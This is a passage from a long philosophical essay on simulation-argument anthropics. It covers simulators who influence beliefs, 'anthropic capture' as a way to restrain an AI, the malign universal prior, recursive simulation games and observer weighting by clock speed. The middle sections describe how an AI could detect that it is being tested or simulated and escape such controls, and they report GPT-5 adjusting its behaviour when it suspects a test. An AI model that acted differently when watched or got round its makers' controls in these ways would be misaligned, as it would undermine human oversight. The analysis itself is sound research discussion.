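Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on civilisations running mostly ancestor-simulations, though the critic also claims that this is a hidden condition, since otherwise we would more likely be in a simulation of some other kind. The argument requires only a comparison between the number of people in simulations that look unsimulated and the number of unsimulated people. Suppose there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and 999 in every thousand of them can see their simulator in the sky. Ancestor-simulations are then a tiny minority, but they still contain a thousand people for each unsimulated one. We see no simulator in the sky, so we should ignore the worlds that have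 one and put the odds that we are simulated at 1,000 to 1.

In a related argument, Grace guesses that for any apparent place in the universe, at least a thousand minds are right in thinking they are there for each one that is wrong. Running a brain takes about the same resources whether or not it is in touch with the real world, and she asks why a civilisation would devote more resources to misled minds than to others. Ancestor-simulations might take very few resources, but so do an astronomical number of other things, and because resources are finite, most of those things will never happen.

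One commenter replies with invented figures. Suppose a trillion humans live before anyone can run ancestor-simulations, and their descendants then create a million trillion virtual minds, one in 10,000 of which wrongly believes that it lives in the earlier period. Nearly all minds are then right about where they are. But of those that believe they live in the earlier period, a hundred trillion are wrong and only a trillion are right, so someone with that belief has a 99% chance of being wrong. The average error rate across all places therefore tells us little about the error rate in a place that simulators favour. Answering a similar comment, Grace questions the ratio of misled minds to people who really live in the earlier period, because she sees no reason why it should be so high.

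Some simulators would have a reason to make their worlds look unsimulated. In *Our Reality*, the AI running the simulation wants to know what unsimulated species build, so the people it simulates should believe what unsimulated people would believe. If they saw their simulator in the sky, they might make different decisions about AI, which would make the results useless. Simulators who wanted entertainment would have less reason to hide the simulation. The post also predicts that a friend who works at OpenAI should be less likely to notice or accept a glitch than a friend at a malaria charity, whose reaction wouldn't affect the AI that humans build.

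Such simulators wouldn't need to stop people from wondering whether they are simulated. Alexander's earlier essay *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019) points out that every civilisation probably wonders about this at some stage, so a good copy of one would too. Hanson noted in 2001 that if many people in the simulators' own history said they were probably simulated, it might even be a problem if too few people in the simulation said so. Widespread belief in simulation is therefore weak evidence at best, because it is expected both in the base world and in any good imitation of it. Alexander also expects simulators to falsify the results of experiments that could expose the simulation.

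Making a simulated world look unsimulated may take extra computation, however. A commenter on *Our Reality* thinks our physics is far too elaborate for any particular purpose, and expects simulators with limited resources to run a few detailed worlds and many simple ones. Others reply that nobody has ever experienced an atom, and that a simulator could model brains in detail and fill in everything else as people look at it. If they are right, making a world look unsimulated takes little more computation than simulating the brains in it, and simulators who had a use for such worlds could run many of them.

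How much the appearance of our world should lower someone's credence that we are simulated also depends on how they reached that credence. Someone who started by counting every simulated mind still has to adjust for what our world looks like. But Bostrom's formula counts ancestor-simulations, and Thomas counts only people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. The people in both counts already see a world much like ours, so starting from either count and then lowering the odds because the world looks unsimulated uses most of the same evidence twice.

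## Simulators who create observers to influence beliefs

Some simulators might simulate people only to influence somebody else. The Philosophy Defense Force could not reach Dr. Evil on the moon, so it built a duplicate of him to influence the original.

Such a scheme works only if the target knows that copies of it may exist and can't tell whether it is one. The simulator can reward or punish the copies but can't act on the original directly. Since the target might be a copy, it has a reason to do what the simulator wants, so the simulator can influence it even if it is the original.

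A simulator can make up for a weak penalty with a large number of copies. Suppose that giving in costs the original $1,000 and costs a copy nothing, and that the simulator fines every copy that refuses. With one copy, the target is as likely to be the copy as the original, so the fine has to be more than $1,000 to make giving in worthwhile. With a thousand copies, a fine of just over $1 is enough. In general, with $N$ copies, a fine of $F$ and a cost of $C$, giving in is the better bet if

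$$N \times F > C$$

A target who isn't sure whether any copies exist can use the number it would expect if it were the original, as Thomas does. A 1% chance of 100,000 copies is then as persuasive as the certainty of 1,000.

### Credibility and rival threats

In Elga's story the Force never lies. Real simulators might, because only the target's belief in the copies matters to them, and the target never sees the copies. Producing that belief without running any copies would save all the computation. A target who realises this will discount the threat unless it has an independent way to judge the simulator, such as a reliable record of past threats or the ability to predict what the simulator will do. For the threat to work, the target must also believe that the simulator would carry out the penalty, even though punishing a copy that has refused can't change what the original chose.

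The formula is awkward to apply to unverified threats because a stranger who claims to have made a trillion copies of you has a trillion times the leverage of one who claims a single copy, unless your credence in the claim falls as fast as the number rises.

The target must also care what happens to it in a simulation. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that threatening copies with torture has no effect on an agent that cares only about the real world, even if that agent is itself a copy. They think it would be natural for an AI agent's designer to give it such goals.

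A rival simulator can make the opposite threat by creating $M$ copies and fining each one $G$ for giving in. The target should then give in only if $N \times F$ exceeds $M \times G$ by more than $C$. If the two threats are equally strong, they cancel and the target does what it would have done without them. Someone who knows nothing about simulators has no reason to expect either threat to be stronger, so the scheme works only on targets who think they know roughly what most simulators want.

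### Anthropic capture

People have proposed using this kind of uncertainty to restrain a dangerous AI. The AI thinks it may be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. No simulation has to exist, as long as the AI thinks one might. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on the SL4 message board in 2007. Bostrom named it "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he treats it as a way of controlling an AI more capable than its makers.

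Bostrom expects this to work best on AIs with modest goals. Suppose an AI wants only to keep one computer running. If it seizes power in the real world, it is certain to succeed, and if it cooperates, there is a 90% chance that humans will leave the computer on. In a simulation, the simulators keep the computer running for AIs that cooperate and switch it off for those that rebel. With a credence $s$ in being simulated, the AI should cooperate if

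$$s + 0.9\,(1-s) > 1-s$$

which holds whenever $s$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is much harder to restrain. If rebellion would win it a trillion planets in the real world, cooperation would win it none there, and the simulators' reward is a single planet, it should cooperate only if the odds that it is simulated are better than a trillion to one.

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* responds to a practical version of the proposal. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Some AI researchers have suggested training an AI in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating this until it can no longer be sure that it has reached the real world. The supplement argues that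 it could be sure. Unlike the world of a computer game such as Minecraft, the real world contains a plausible account of how the AI came to exist, including evolved primates who could have built it and far more computing power than it takes to run it. An AI could also test its world by making a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market and watching the response. Its makers could easily fake a billion stupid trades over the next day, but not a billion trades that respond as intelligently as people do.

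Developers test AI systems in simulated settings, and some systems detect this. According to a note in If Anyone Builds It, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and adjusts its approach to the kind of test. A system that behaves better because it suspects a test is doing roughly what anthropic capture predicts, though it suspects its own developers rather than an unknown civilisation.

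The arguments about detail and the stock market are strong against human developers as the simulators, but much weaker against a civilisation that can simulate a whole planet. The supplement objects instead that the AI has no reason to think such a civilisation cares how it treats humans. An alien might as easily be upset if the AI *didn't* kill humans. The AI would have to weigh these remote possibilities against the resources humans control on its home planet, which would be useful at the start of its expansion into space.

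The rival-threats problem applies here too, but the two sides may not be evenly matched. Humans facing a hostile AI can't run simulations of it, but people in a world where AI turned out well might be able to, and they would have an obvious motive to reward AIs that spare humans. It is harder to think of anyone who would devote as much computation to rewarding AIs that kill humans. Whether this is enough to make an AI spare humans depends on how many such people it expects there to be and how much they could offer. The supplement expresses strong doubt that any scheme of this kind is plausible enough to sway a superintelligence.

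### An oracle that only predicts

An AI that cares about nothing can't be bribed or threatened, but simulators might still influence it. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also from 2024, Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent Oracle whose only function is to predict what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with neighbouring aliens and must choose between going to war and giving in. For each choice, it asks the Oracle how likely its president is to approve of the outcome ten years later.

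By ordinary calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that a simulation containing only itself and its observations would take very little computation, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. One reason to run them would be to influence real Oracles that reason this way. The Oracle estimates that most civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, so it expects its simulators to favour the aliens. They would show a simulated Oracle a satisfied president if it recommended giving in, and an unhappy one if it recommended war.

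Suppose the ordinary chances of approval are 90% for war and 20% for giving in, and the Oracle is 99% confident that it is in such a simulation. Its predictions are then

$$P(\text{approval} \mid \text{war}) = 0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.9\%$$

$$P(\text{approval} \mid \text{giving in}) = 0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 1 = 99.2\%$$

The Oracle honestly reports these figures, and the humans surrender their territory. It would favour surrender at any credence in the simulation above about 41%.

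Matolcsi finds two mistakes in the humans' method. The first is to overlook that the Oracle's evidence differs from theirs. A poor farmer on the border can argue that nobody who wanted to influence Oracles would bother to simulate a farmer in detail. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. The more serious mistake is to ask only for a probability when the stakes are so unequal. If there are a million simulated decisions, but the real one affects a billion times as much as each, it deserves a thousand times the weight of all the simulated ones together. Matolcsi therefore recommends acting mostly as if one lived in the base world, even if one probably doesn't.

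This is a good answer for people who care about the total consequences of their decisions. But they would have to ask the Oracle about consequences in the base world, and they can only check its answers against what they observe.

### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

The Oracle story is a simplified version of an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about the universal prior, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Take a computer $U$ that can run any program, and a string of data $x$ written in zeros and ones. The universal prior gives $x$ the probability

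$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict what follows 0101, you compare $M(01010)$ with $M(01011)$. The method formalises the preference for simple explanations, but it ignores running time. A short program that takes billions of years to simulate a universe outweighs a slightly longer one that gives the same answer at once.

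Christiano argues that if people used this method for important decisions, beings inside some of the programs could manipulate the result. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Some very short programs generate whole universes with simple laws.
2. Intelligent beings with goals evolve in some of these universes and come to control much of them.
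3. A program must also specify which part of its universe to output. Beings who understand their own physics can work out the simplest ways of doing this and take control of the places concerned.
4. Some of them want to influence other universes, and realise that people elsewhere may use the universal prior to make important decisions.
5. They simulate those people, work out what data they would feed into the prior, and output the same data.
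6. The program containing these beings is short enough to have a large share of the weight among programs that fit the data.
7. When an important decision arrives, they change their output to produce the prediction that suits them.

Xu illustrates the third step from our side. Some program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control what that program predicts by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, but beings in other universes would look for simpler ones.

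For the first two steps, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. He guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading the output would together take about 16 bytes, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes with intelligent life in general. He estimates that the data leading up to an important decision contain a million bytes of information or more.

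The sixth step is the most difficult. An honest program that simulates our universe and reads off our camera also has to specify where the camera is, which takes many bits. Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long. If a program containing manipulators is 990 bits long, it has 1,024 times the weight and accounts for 99.9% of the prediction. If it is 1,010 bits long, it accounts for only 0.1%.

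Manipulators can save bits by ignoring most possible data. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so they need to influence only people whose version of the prior uses a language in which the manipulators' universe is simple. Xu guesses that such people live in between one universe in a million and one in a billion. If the manipulators also ignore unimportant decisions, which he estimates are 999 in every 1,000, they can concentrate their predictions by a factor of between a billion and a trillion. This saves 30 to 40 bits, which is more than enough to reverse the result in the example.

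### Objections and later replies

Xu argues that a program that predicts accurately and then switches to lying need not be longer than one that just predicts accurately, because nobody writes the switch into the program. The program specifies only a simple universe, and the beings who evolve there decide to be accurate until lying benefits them.

The universal prior's total error in predicting data from any computable source also has a proven limit, which depends on the length of the shortest program for that source. Manipulators therefore can't lie for long without losing their weight in the prediction, but they may need only one lie at the right moment. A commenter on the argument adds that they could lie about the results of options that people are unlikely to choose, since nobody would then find out.

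#### Finding the output

*Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”* argues that manipulators could never learn which part of their universe the program outputs, because the output affects nothing inside that universe and so gives them no evidence. In an exchange with Christiano below the post, its author gives the example of a simple computer with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. This leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, which the manipulators could not narrow down without evidence, however intelligent they were.

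Christiano replies that the honest program faces the same difficulty, because very few simple output rules read the pixels of one camera on Earth. Manipulators can write their message in many conspicuous places at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter or the most energetic events in the universe, and he expects simple rules to pick out such places more often than the camera. He grants that the camera has an advantage because it exists earlier in history, when the world has fewer interesting things to read. The manipulators also needn't put much of their effort into the attempt. If they try it with a probability of only 1%, they lose about 7 bits.

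I think this answers the objection that manipulation is impossible, since manipulators only have to beat the honest program, not find the output with certainty. It doesn't show that they would succeed, because that depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate.

#### What manipulators can compute

The universal prior is uncomputable, so no program can calculate it exactly. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* that beings inside a program therefore can't use the prior or simulate anyone who does. One reply is that understanding a method well enough to influence it can take far less computation than running it. But people in our world can't use the exact prior either, so the malign-prior argument can only apply to approximations of it.

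One approximation, a speed prior, also penalises programs for running slowly. This should put manipulators at a disadvantage, because their universe has to run long enough for them to evolve and simulate ours. It may not eliminate them, since a fast program can still search for and run other programs that waste time. Xu also considers making the programming language depend on exact details of our history. Manipulators would then have to simulate that history very precisely to know whether their universe was simple in the chosen language.

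#### Rival manipulators

Manipulators with opposite goals might cancel one another out, as rival threats do. Xu answers that weight falls so quickly as program length increases that a single simple universe might dominate any particular decision. Even if manipulators in a hundred equally influential universes wanted different things, those in each universe could attempt manipulation with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains. Christiano expects rivals to reach bargains early in their histories to avoid wasting resources. The Oracle story suggests they might agree that we should hand power to an AI that estimates what possible simulators value and serves all of them.

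#### Simulated predictors

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why he became less sceptical of the argument. He calls the universe that uses the prior Predictoria and the universe that tries to influence it Adversaria. In a version he quotes from Wei Dai, the two have the same laws of physics, and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Specifying one simulation inside Adversaria takes about as many bits as specifying one planet inside Predictoria, since both pick out one spot in a whole universe. Each simulation therefore has about the same weight as the real planet, and together they have about a trillion times as much. Adversaria can also stop each simulation shortly after interfering with it and use the computers for a new one that starts later, so its weight needn't decline as Predictoria keeps observing nothing unusual.

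Wyeth's view changed because the universal prior doesn't take into account that something in the world must be computing it. Under the prior, the data could have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it is an unlikely coincidence that they come from a robot. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers helps to explain that coincidence. Wyeth compares this to arguing that you would be unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock unless a thinking God had wanted you to exist.

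He still doubts that the argument succeeds, because it requires a lot of both universes. Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have plenty of computing power, care a great deal about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Predictoria has to be able to work out what Adversaria wants. The fear of interference should also fade over time, because few moments have short descriptions. There are only about two million descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so over a trillion seconds (about 32,000 years) at most one second in 500,000 can have a description that short. But the fear should fade slowly, and Predictoria might have reason to worry for many years, especially around important moments. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably can't be manipulated in practice.

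A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests a policy of refusing to cooperate with manipulators. If they simulate only agents that would respond, they have no reason to simulate one that never does. Another commenter replies that the agent's own model of the world would predict that most of its options lead to disaster, and that this wouldn't look like a threat. An agent can't choose well while ignoring its beliefs about what its actions will do. Refusal makes more sense for someone like Dr. Evil, who has received an explicit threat and knows who sent it.

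### Players who know that their game is simulated

In all of these cases, the target has to guess whether anyone is simulating it. Kovarik and colleagues instead study AI agents that know simulations are running and even watch them. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

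Players who are shown one simulation of their game in advance know that they are the real ones, so they still defect. In a recursive joint simulation, the simulated players also watch a simulation first, and so do the players inside that one. Each time the device is due to start another simulation, there is a chance, say 1%, that it doesn't. The innermost players then act without having seen a simulation, those one level up watch them and act, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' choices affect the score, and the simulated players care only about that score.

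Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any of the simulations. A player who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. Defecting would then bring 5 points instead of 3. But there is a 99% chance that other players are watching, in which case the defection would spread upwards until the real players defect and get 1 point each. If $p$ is the chance that each simulation goes ahead, defecting has an expected score of

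$$5\,(1-p) + 1 \times p = 5 - 4p$$

This is 1.04 when $p$ is 0.99, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these scores, cooperation is stable for any $p$ above 1/2. No simulator has to promise anything or hurt anyone, because the players one level up have their own reasons to defect after seeing a defection.

The main result is that this set-up is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with a chance $p$ of another round each time. Players see the simulations below them just as players in a repeated game remember earlier rounds. However many simulations players have watched, they assign probability $p^n(1-p)$ to being $n$ levels below reality, the same as the probability that a repeated game will last exactly $n$ more rounds.

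SIA gives the same result, and so does SSA if the reference class contains only exact duplicates, because at most one pair of players in the whole structure has watched any given number of simulations. SSA with a wider class gives a different result, but it also gives strange answers in ordinary repeated games. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a game has one round or two, it gives a player in the first round a credence of only 1/3 that there will be a second.

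But simulation doesn't guarantee a good outcome. When $p$ is high enough, almost any outcome can be stable, as in repeated games, as long as it leaves every player better off than the worst the others could force on them. For example, one player could insist on exploiting the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Mutual defection also remains stable. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if each hopes to gain from it.

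Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also collapses if the players know the maximum number of simulations. Players who have watched that many know they are real, so they defect. Players one level down can foresee this, so they gain nothing by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies at every level down to the innermost.

The players must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality, which is easy to arrange for simple programs. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does. Each gives a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs a donation of up to $100,000. Cecile runs the nested simulations and donates what the outermost programs choose. The programs receive only numbers, so they can't tell whether they are being simulated. If they had to make the payments themselves through Alice's and Bob's online bank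 accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks.

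## What a changed clock speed does to observers

Alice's and Bob's programs receive only a list of donations, so they give the same answers whether Cecile runs them on a fast computer or a slow one. People in a simulated world are in a similar position if all their information comes from inside it. A simulator could run a century of their history in an afternoon or over a million years, and they would observe the same things.

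Felt duration is how long a stretch of time seems to the person living through it, and it can differ from both host time and inside time. Suppose a simulated woman waits for a bus for one hour by her own watch, and the computer takes 100 hours by the simulators' clocks to simulate her wait. Because she is bored, the wait may feel to her like two hours.

Felt duration is more than a belief about how much time has passed. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), imagines someone who has six minutes of pain but believes it lasted five. The mistake doesn't shorten the pain. But a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it actually took a few seconds. Some philosophers think people's thoughts speed up in such emergencies, so outside events seem slow by comparison.

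### Why a uniform change leaves no trace

In a uniform clock change, the simulator changes the speed of the whole simulation relative to host time. Let $s_n$ be the complete state of the simulated world after $n$ steps of the program, including every clock, diary and brain. If the world takes no input from outside, a fixed rule $F$ produces each state from the one before:

$$s_{n+1} = F(s_n)$$

Let $\tau(n)$ be the host time at which the computer completes step $n$. Slowing or pausing the computer changes $\tau$, but $\tau$ doesn't appear in the rule. Two runs that start from the same $s_0$ therefore have the same $s_1$, hence the same $s_2$, and so on, whatever their timing.

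Everything people can consult at step $n$, from telescopes to their own memories, is part of $s_n$, so they observe the same things in both runs. They also measure the same rates, because they have to use inside clocks:

$$\text{measured rate} = \frac{\text{events recorded}}{\text{ticks of an inside clock}}$$

Slowing a simulation doesn't change the rates that people inside it measure, because their clocks slow down with everything else. A pulse of 70 beats a minute stays at 70 even if the computer stops for a thousand years between two beats. Trends that people plot against their own calendar, including trends in AI capability, don't change either.

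Bostrom (2006) notes in *Quantity of experience* that two identical deterministic computers go through identical states if they run the same program from the same start. If the program uses random numbers, two runs can diverge, but changing the clock speed doesn't change the probability of each possible history as long as the random numbers don't depend on host time.

Strictly, this proves only that the records match. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft paper on wellbeing, argues that experience has to keep pace as well. If a simulator slowed all of a person's mental functions but not their experience, they could experience talking to you before the conversation took place. The modest assumption that conscious reactions accompany their usual mental functions is enough to rule this out.

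The order in which the computer visits the states can change too. *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience*, a mailing-list post from 2001, considers a computer that sometimes steps backwards, so that the post's readers might un-read and re-read it half a dozen times. If every backward step exactly restores an earlier state, they will remember reading it once. It is harder to say whether they had the experience once or several times, and they can't tell from their memories.

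The proof fails if something carries outside timing into the simulated world. The rule then becomes

$$s_{n+1} = F(s_n, u(\tau(n)))$$

where $u$ is a signal that varies with host time. For example, suppose the simulators send a greeting once every host day. If the simulation runs at the same speed as the host world, a greeting arrives once a day by inside clocks. If it runs 100 times slower, one arrives every 14.4 minutes. The inhabitants would notice the change, though they couldn't tell whether their world had slowed down or the simulators had become more talkative.

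Such a channel can arise by accident. If the computer's memory develops faults at a steady rate per host year and nobody corrects them, a run 100 times slower will have 100 times as many faults per inside year.

### Slowing minds but not clocks

A selective clock change alters the speed of some simulated processes relative to others, and is much harder to hide. If minds run at a tenth of their normal speed and nothing else changes, a day feels like 2.4 hours, and the second hand of a watch seems to move ten times as fast. A cup dropped from one metre still hits the floor in 0.45 seconds, but the fall feels like 0.045 seconds. Measured by the clock, a reaction that used to take a fifth of a second takes two seconds, and a novel that used to take eight hours to read takes 80.

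Mogensen argues that if time itself passed more slowly, we would slow down with it and presumably not notice, but that we would expect to feel a mismatch between our own speed and that of outside events.

A simulator could hide the change, but it would have to edit people's memories of how fast the world used to seem, along with typing records, published reaction times and anything else that shows what people could once do in an hour. Even then, people would still be slow enough to drop cups and crash cars, but they would think they had always been this clumsy.

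If minds had run at a tenth of the speed from the beginning, nobody would remember a faster past. Mogensen thinks that time seems neither fast nor slow to a hummingbird or a digital mind that perceives the world as it normally does, and the same would presumably be true of these people. But their neuroscientists might find that nerve signals travelled at a tenth of the speed their chemistry predicts. The simulator would then have to change the chemistry or falsify the measurements, and so would be manipulating what people observe as well as the speed of their minds.

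### Histories with missing years

People often describe a simulator as "altering time" when it has actually left part of a history out. It might start the simulation late and give everyone memories of an earlier life, skip a period and supply memories of it, or stop the simulation early. Take a person who was apparently born in 1980 and looks back on their life in 2020:

| What the simulator does | Apparent age in 2020 | Years actually lived by 2020 |
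|---|---|---|
| Runs the whole history, at any uniform speed | 40 | 40 |
| Starts in 2000 with implanted memories | 40 | 20 |
| Skips 1990 to 2000 and supplies memories of it | 40 | 30 |
| Runs everything until 2030, then stops | 40 | 40 |

In a slowed simulation, the person's memories of 1995 come from living through it. If the simulation started in 2000, those memories have another source. The simulator may have copied them from a person in the base world or in an earlier run, so they could still be accurate about somebody, but they are not evidence that this person lived through 1995.

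*The Subject in Subjective Time* illustrates the difference with two arcade games. One speeds up your brain so that you live through decades in a few minutes. The other also takes a few minutes, but gives you false memories of having lived those decades. Afterward, you remember the same life whichever game you played. The example is about which game matters more to your wellbeing, but the games also differ in how many observer-moments they contain, because the first gives you decades of experience and the second only a few minutes.

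Stopping a simulation early leaves its past intact and affects only predictions. Nobody inside can observe the stop. Up to that point, a simulation that stops for good is identical to one that resumes after a thousand years, so no evidence available in 2029 could distinguish them.

Simulators have more reason to skip years than to slow them down. Pieri argues in *The Simplicity Assumption and Some Implications of the Simulation Argument* that simulators are more likely to run simulations that take less computation. Simulating a century takes the same number of steps at any clock speed, but starting in its last decade avoids nine-tenths of them. The saving may be smaller in practice, because a simulator that starts late has to invent millions of memories, letters and buildings that fit together. Inventing them could use up much of the computation saved, unless the simulator can load a saved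 state from another run.

### Whether identical records mean equal weight

The invariance result doesn't determine how confident people should be that they are in a slow simulation. Running a simulation twice also leaves everybody's records unchanged, but most ways of counting give two runs twice the weight of one.

Duplication is Bostrom's name for the view that two brains in identical states have two separate streams of experience. If it were false, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state already exists somewhere, nobody could cause any pain.

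He also argues that science in such a universe depends on Duplication. Suppose the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Most people who measure it get 2.7, but somewhere a few get 3.1 by mistake. If identical experiences counted only once, experiences of reading 3.1 would be as common as experiences of reading 2.7, and we could learn nothing about the temperature from our own reading.

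Bostrom also argues that the amount of experience can be fractional. His example is a conscious program running on a computer whose logic gates each give the right output 99% of the time. By luck, one run contains no errors. If the gates were completely random, an error-free run would match the program only by accident and wouldn't be conscious. Because there is no natural point between reliable and random gates at which consciousness would suddenly disappear, Bostrom suggests that a run in between might contain, say, 0.85 of a stream of experience, which would feel to the person exactly like a whole one.

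If he is right, the amount of experience can change while its duration and character stay the same, and the person can't detect the change. But his fractions depend on how reliable the components are, and he doesn't apply the idea to slowed runs. Showing that slowness adds to the amount of experience takes a separate argument.

### Felt time, host time and computation

Suppose a simulator runs the same year twice from the same starting state, once at the speed of the host world and once 100 times slower. You know this, but not which run you are in. If you weight the runs by felt time, they count equally, so you should be 50% confident that you are in the slow one. If you weight them by host time, the slow run counts 100 times as much, so you should be 99% confident that you are in it.

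In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom tentatively favours subjective time, meaning the amount of thought and experience that actually takes place, not how long people believe an interval to be. He says that nothing later in the chapter depends on this choice.

Bostrom's usual test, which is to ask how bets would turn out, supports him here. If you bet once a day by your own calendar, you make 365 bets in each run, so even odds are fair. Host time would give odds of 100 to 1 only if somebody offered you a bet once every host day. But in the slow run, the offers would then come every 14.4 minutes and you would know which run you were in. (On Adlam's view, of course, neither set of bets would reveal anything except how much you care about each copy.)

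Host time can still affect whom a simulator selects. Suppose the two runs happen one after the other, and the simulator picks a random moment from the whole 101 host years and sends a message to your copy in whichever run is under way. If you get the message and know how the simulator chose the moment, you should be 99% confident that you are in the slow run. The message is ordinary evidence, because your copy in the slow run was more likely to get it, so this conclusion doesn't require giving slow observer-moments extra weight.

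Pauses are also a problem for counting by host time. A digital computer with a slower clock performs the same operations with longer waits between them. If the waits count, a simulator could freeze someone for a million years, and that instant would outweigh the rest of an 80-year life by 12,500 to 1. If they don't count, slowing the clock adds nothing and the ratio returns to 1 to 1. Someone who thinks experience continues for as long as the computer holds its state could accept the weight of the frozen instant. Mogensen considers a similar possibility for ordinary perception, in which the mind holds each image until the next one replaces it, as a flat-screen display does.

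Counting by host time would change the simulation argument. On Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could run a million human histories in a second. If it ran them one after another, each would last a millionth of a second and have almost no weight compared with the history of the base world. Running them in parallel would make each last the full second and multiply their total weight by a million. The computer would do the same work and simulate the same lives either way, so it is hard to believe that the schedule should matter this much.

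### Weight from a share of the universe

One theory, however, leads naturally to something like host time. Hal Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) applies the universal prior, a method of prediction that favours short programs, to the question of which observer you are. Finney proposes that the larger the share of all possible programs that would produce a pattern, the more likely you are to be that pattern. The shortest programs that produce someone like you probably generate a whole universe and then locate you in it.

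The second part is where duration matters. Suppose the universe lasts for a time $T$ and the program has to pick out an observer-moment of length $d$. There are $T/d$ intervals of that length, so specifying one takes about $\log_2(T/d)$ bits. Each bit halves the weight, which gives

$$2^{-\log_2(T/d)} = \frac{d}{T}$$

An observer-moment that lasts 100 times as long takes about 6.6 fewer bits to locate, so it has 100 times the weight. The same reasoning applies to space, so a mind on a larger computer also takes fewer bits to locate.

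In a follow-up message, *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney argues that speeding up or miniaturising human minds would reduce their weight. If people learn to do either, we should be surprised to find ourselves among those minds, unless there are enough of them to make up for the lost weight. A simulator could presumably give its observers more weight by slowing them down, but only if it kept the whole computer occupied. If it slowed a simulation by giving it a hundredth of a shared machine for 100 times as long, the smaller share would cancel out the longer running time.

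Finney acknowledges that his theory, like the universal prior it draws on, is uncomputable and depends on the choice of programming language. The factor of 100 also depends on how the program finds its target. If it looks for the millionth step of the simulation instead of a moment of host time, the fast and slow runs are equally easy to locate. Finney had adopted Wei Dai's proposal about shares of a universe's resources, but Dai explains in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* that he had moved away from the position by 2007.

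Weighting observers by the number of operations the computer performs gives the fast and slow runs equal weight if they differ only in clock speed. But a simulation can also be slow because its program is inefficient. If the slow run uses 100 times as many operations to produce the same year, its observers get 100 times the weight, and a simulator could increase its observers' weight by making the computer do pointless work. Under a speed prior, such as the one in Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002), wasted work would instead lower the slow run's weight.

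### Weighting by the size of a mind

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, weights observer-moments by the size of the mind as well as by time. Conscious animals vastly outnumber humans, so a random observer-moment would probably belong to an animal, but Pereira suggests that human minds may contain enough extra experience to offset their smaller numbers. Similarly, water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans.

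Pereira treats a faster clock as one way of having more experience per unit of time. A simulated year run 100 times slower would then contain a hundredth of the experience per host second for 100 times as long, so it would have the same weight as an identical year run at the original speed. Simulators could still increase the weight of their observers by giving them larger minds. But people with larger minds would presumably have different experiences, so this wouldn't work for exact copies of existing people.

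He uses the weighting to argue that we will probably never create superintelligent AI, because its vast minds would make ours atypical. Suppose the prior odds are even, and that humans will have had only 1% of all weighted experience if such AI is created. Leaving animals aside, being human is then 100 times more likely if the AI never exists, so the odds become 100 to 1 against it. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would cancel this shift, because a future with 100 times as much experience would start with 100 times the weight.

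Pereira's support for the weighting is also rather weak. He introduces it partly because humans would otherwise be untypical, and he admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to outweigh those of all the animals. If we choose a measure because it makes us typical, we shouldn't put much trust in predictions that depend on our being typical.

The table gives the weight of the fast year relative to the slow one under each way of counting.

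| Way of counting | Slower clock, same machine | Same clock, 100 times as many operations |
|---|---|---|
| Felt time | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Host time | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Operations performed | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
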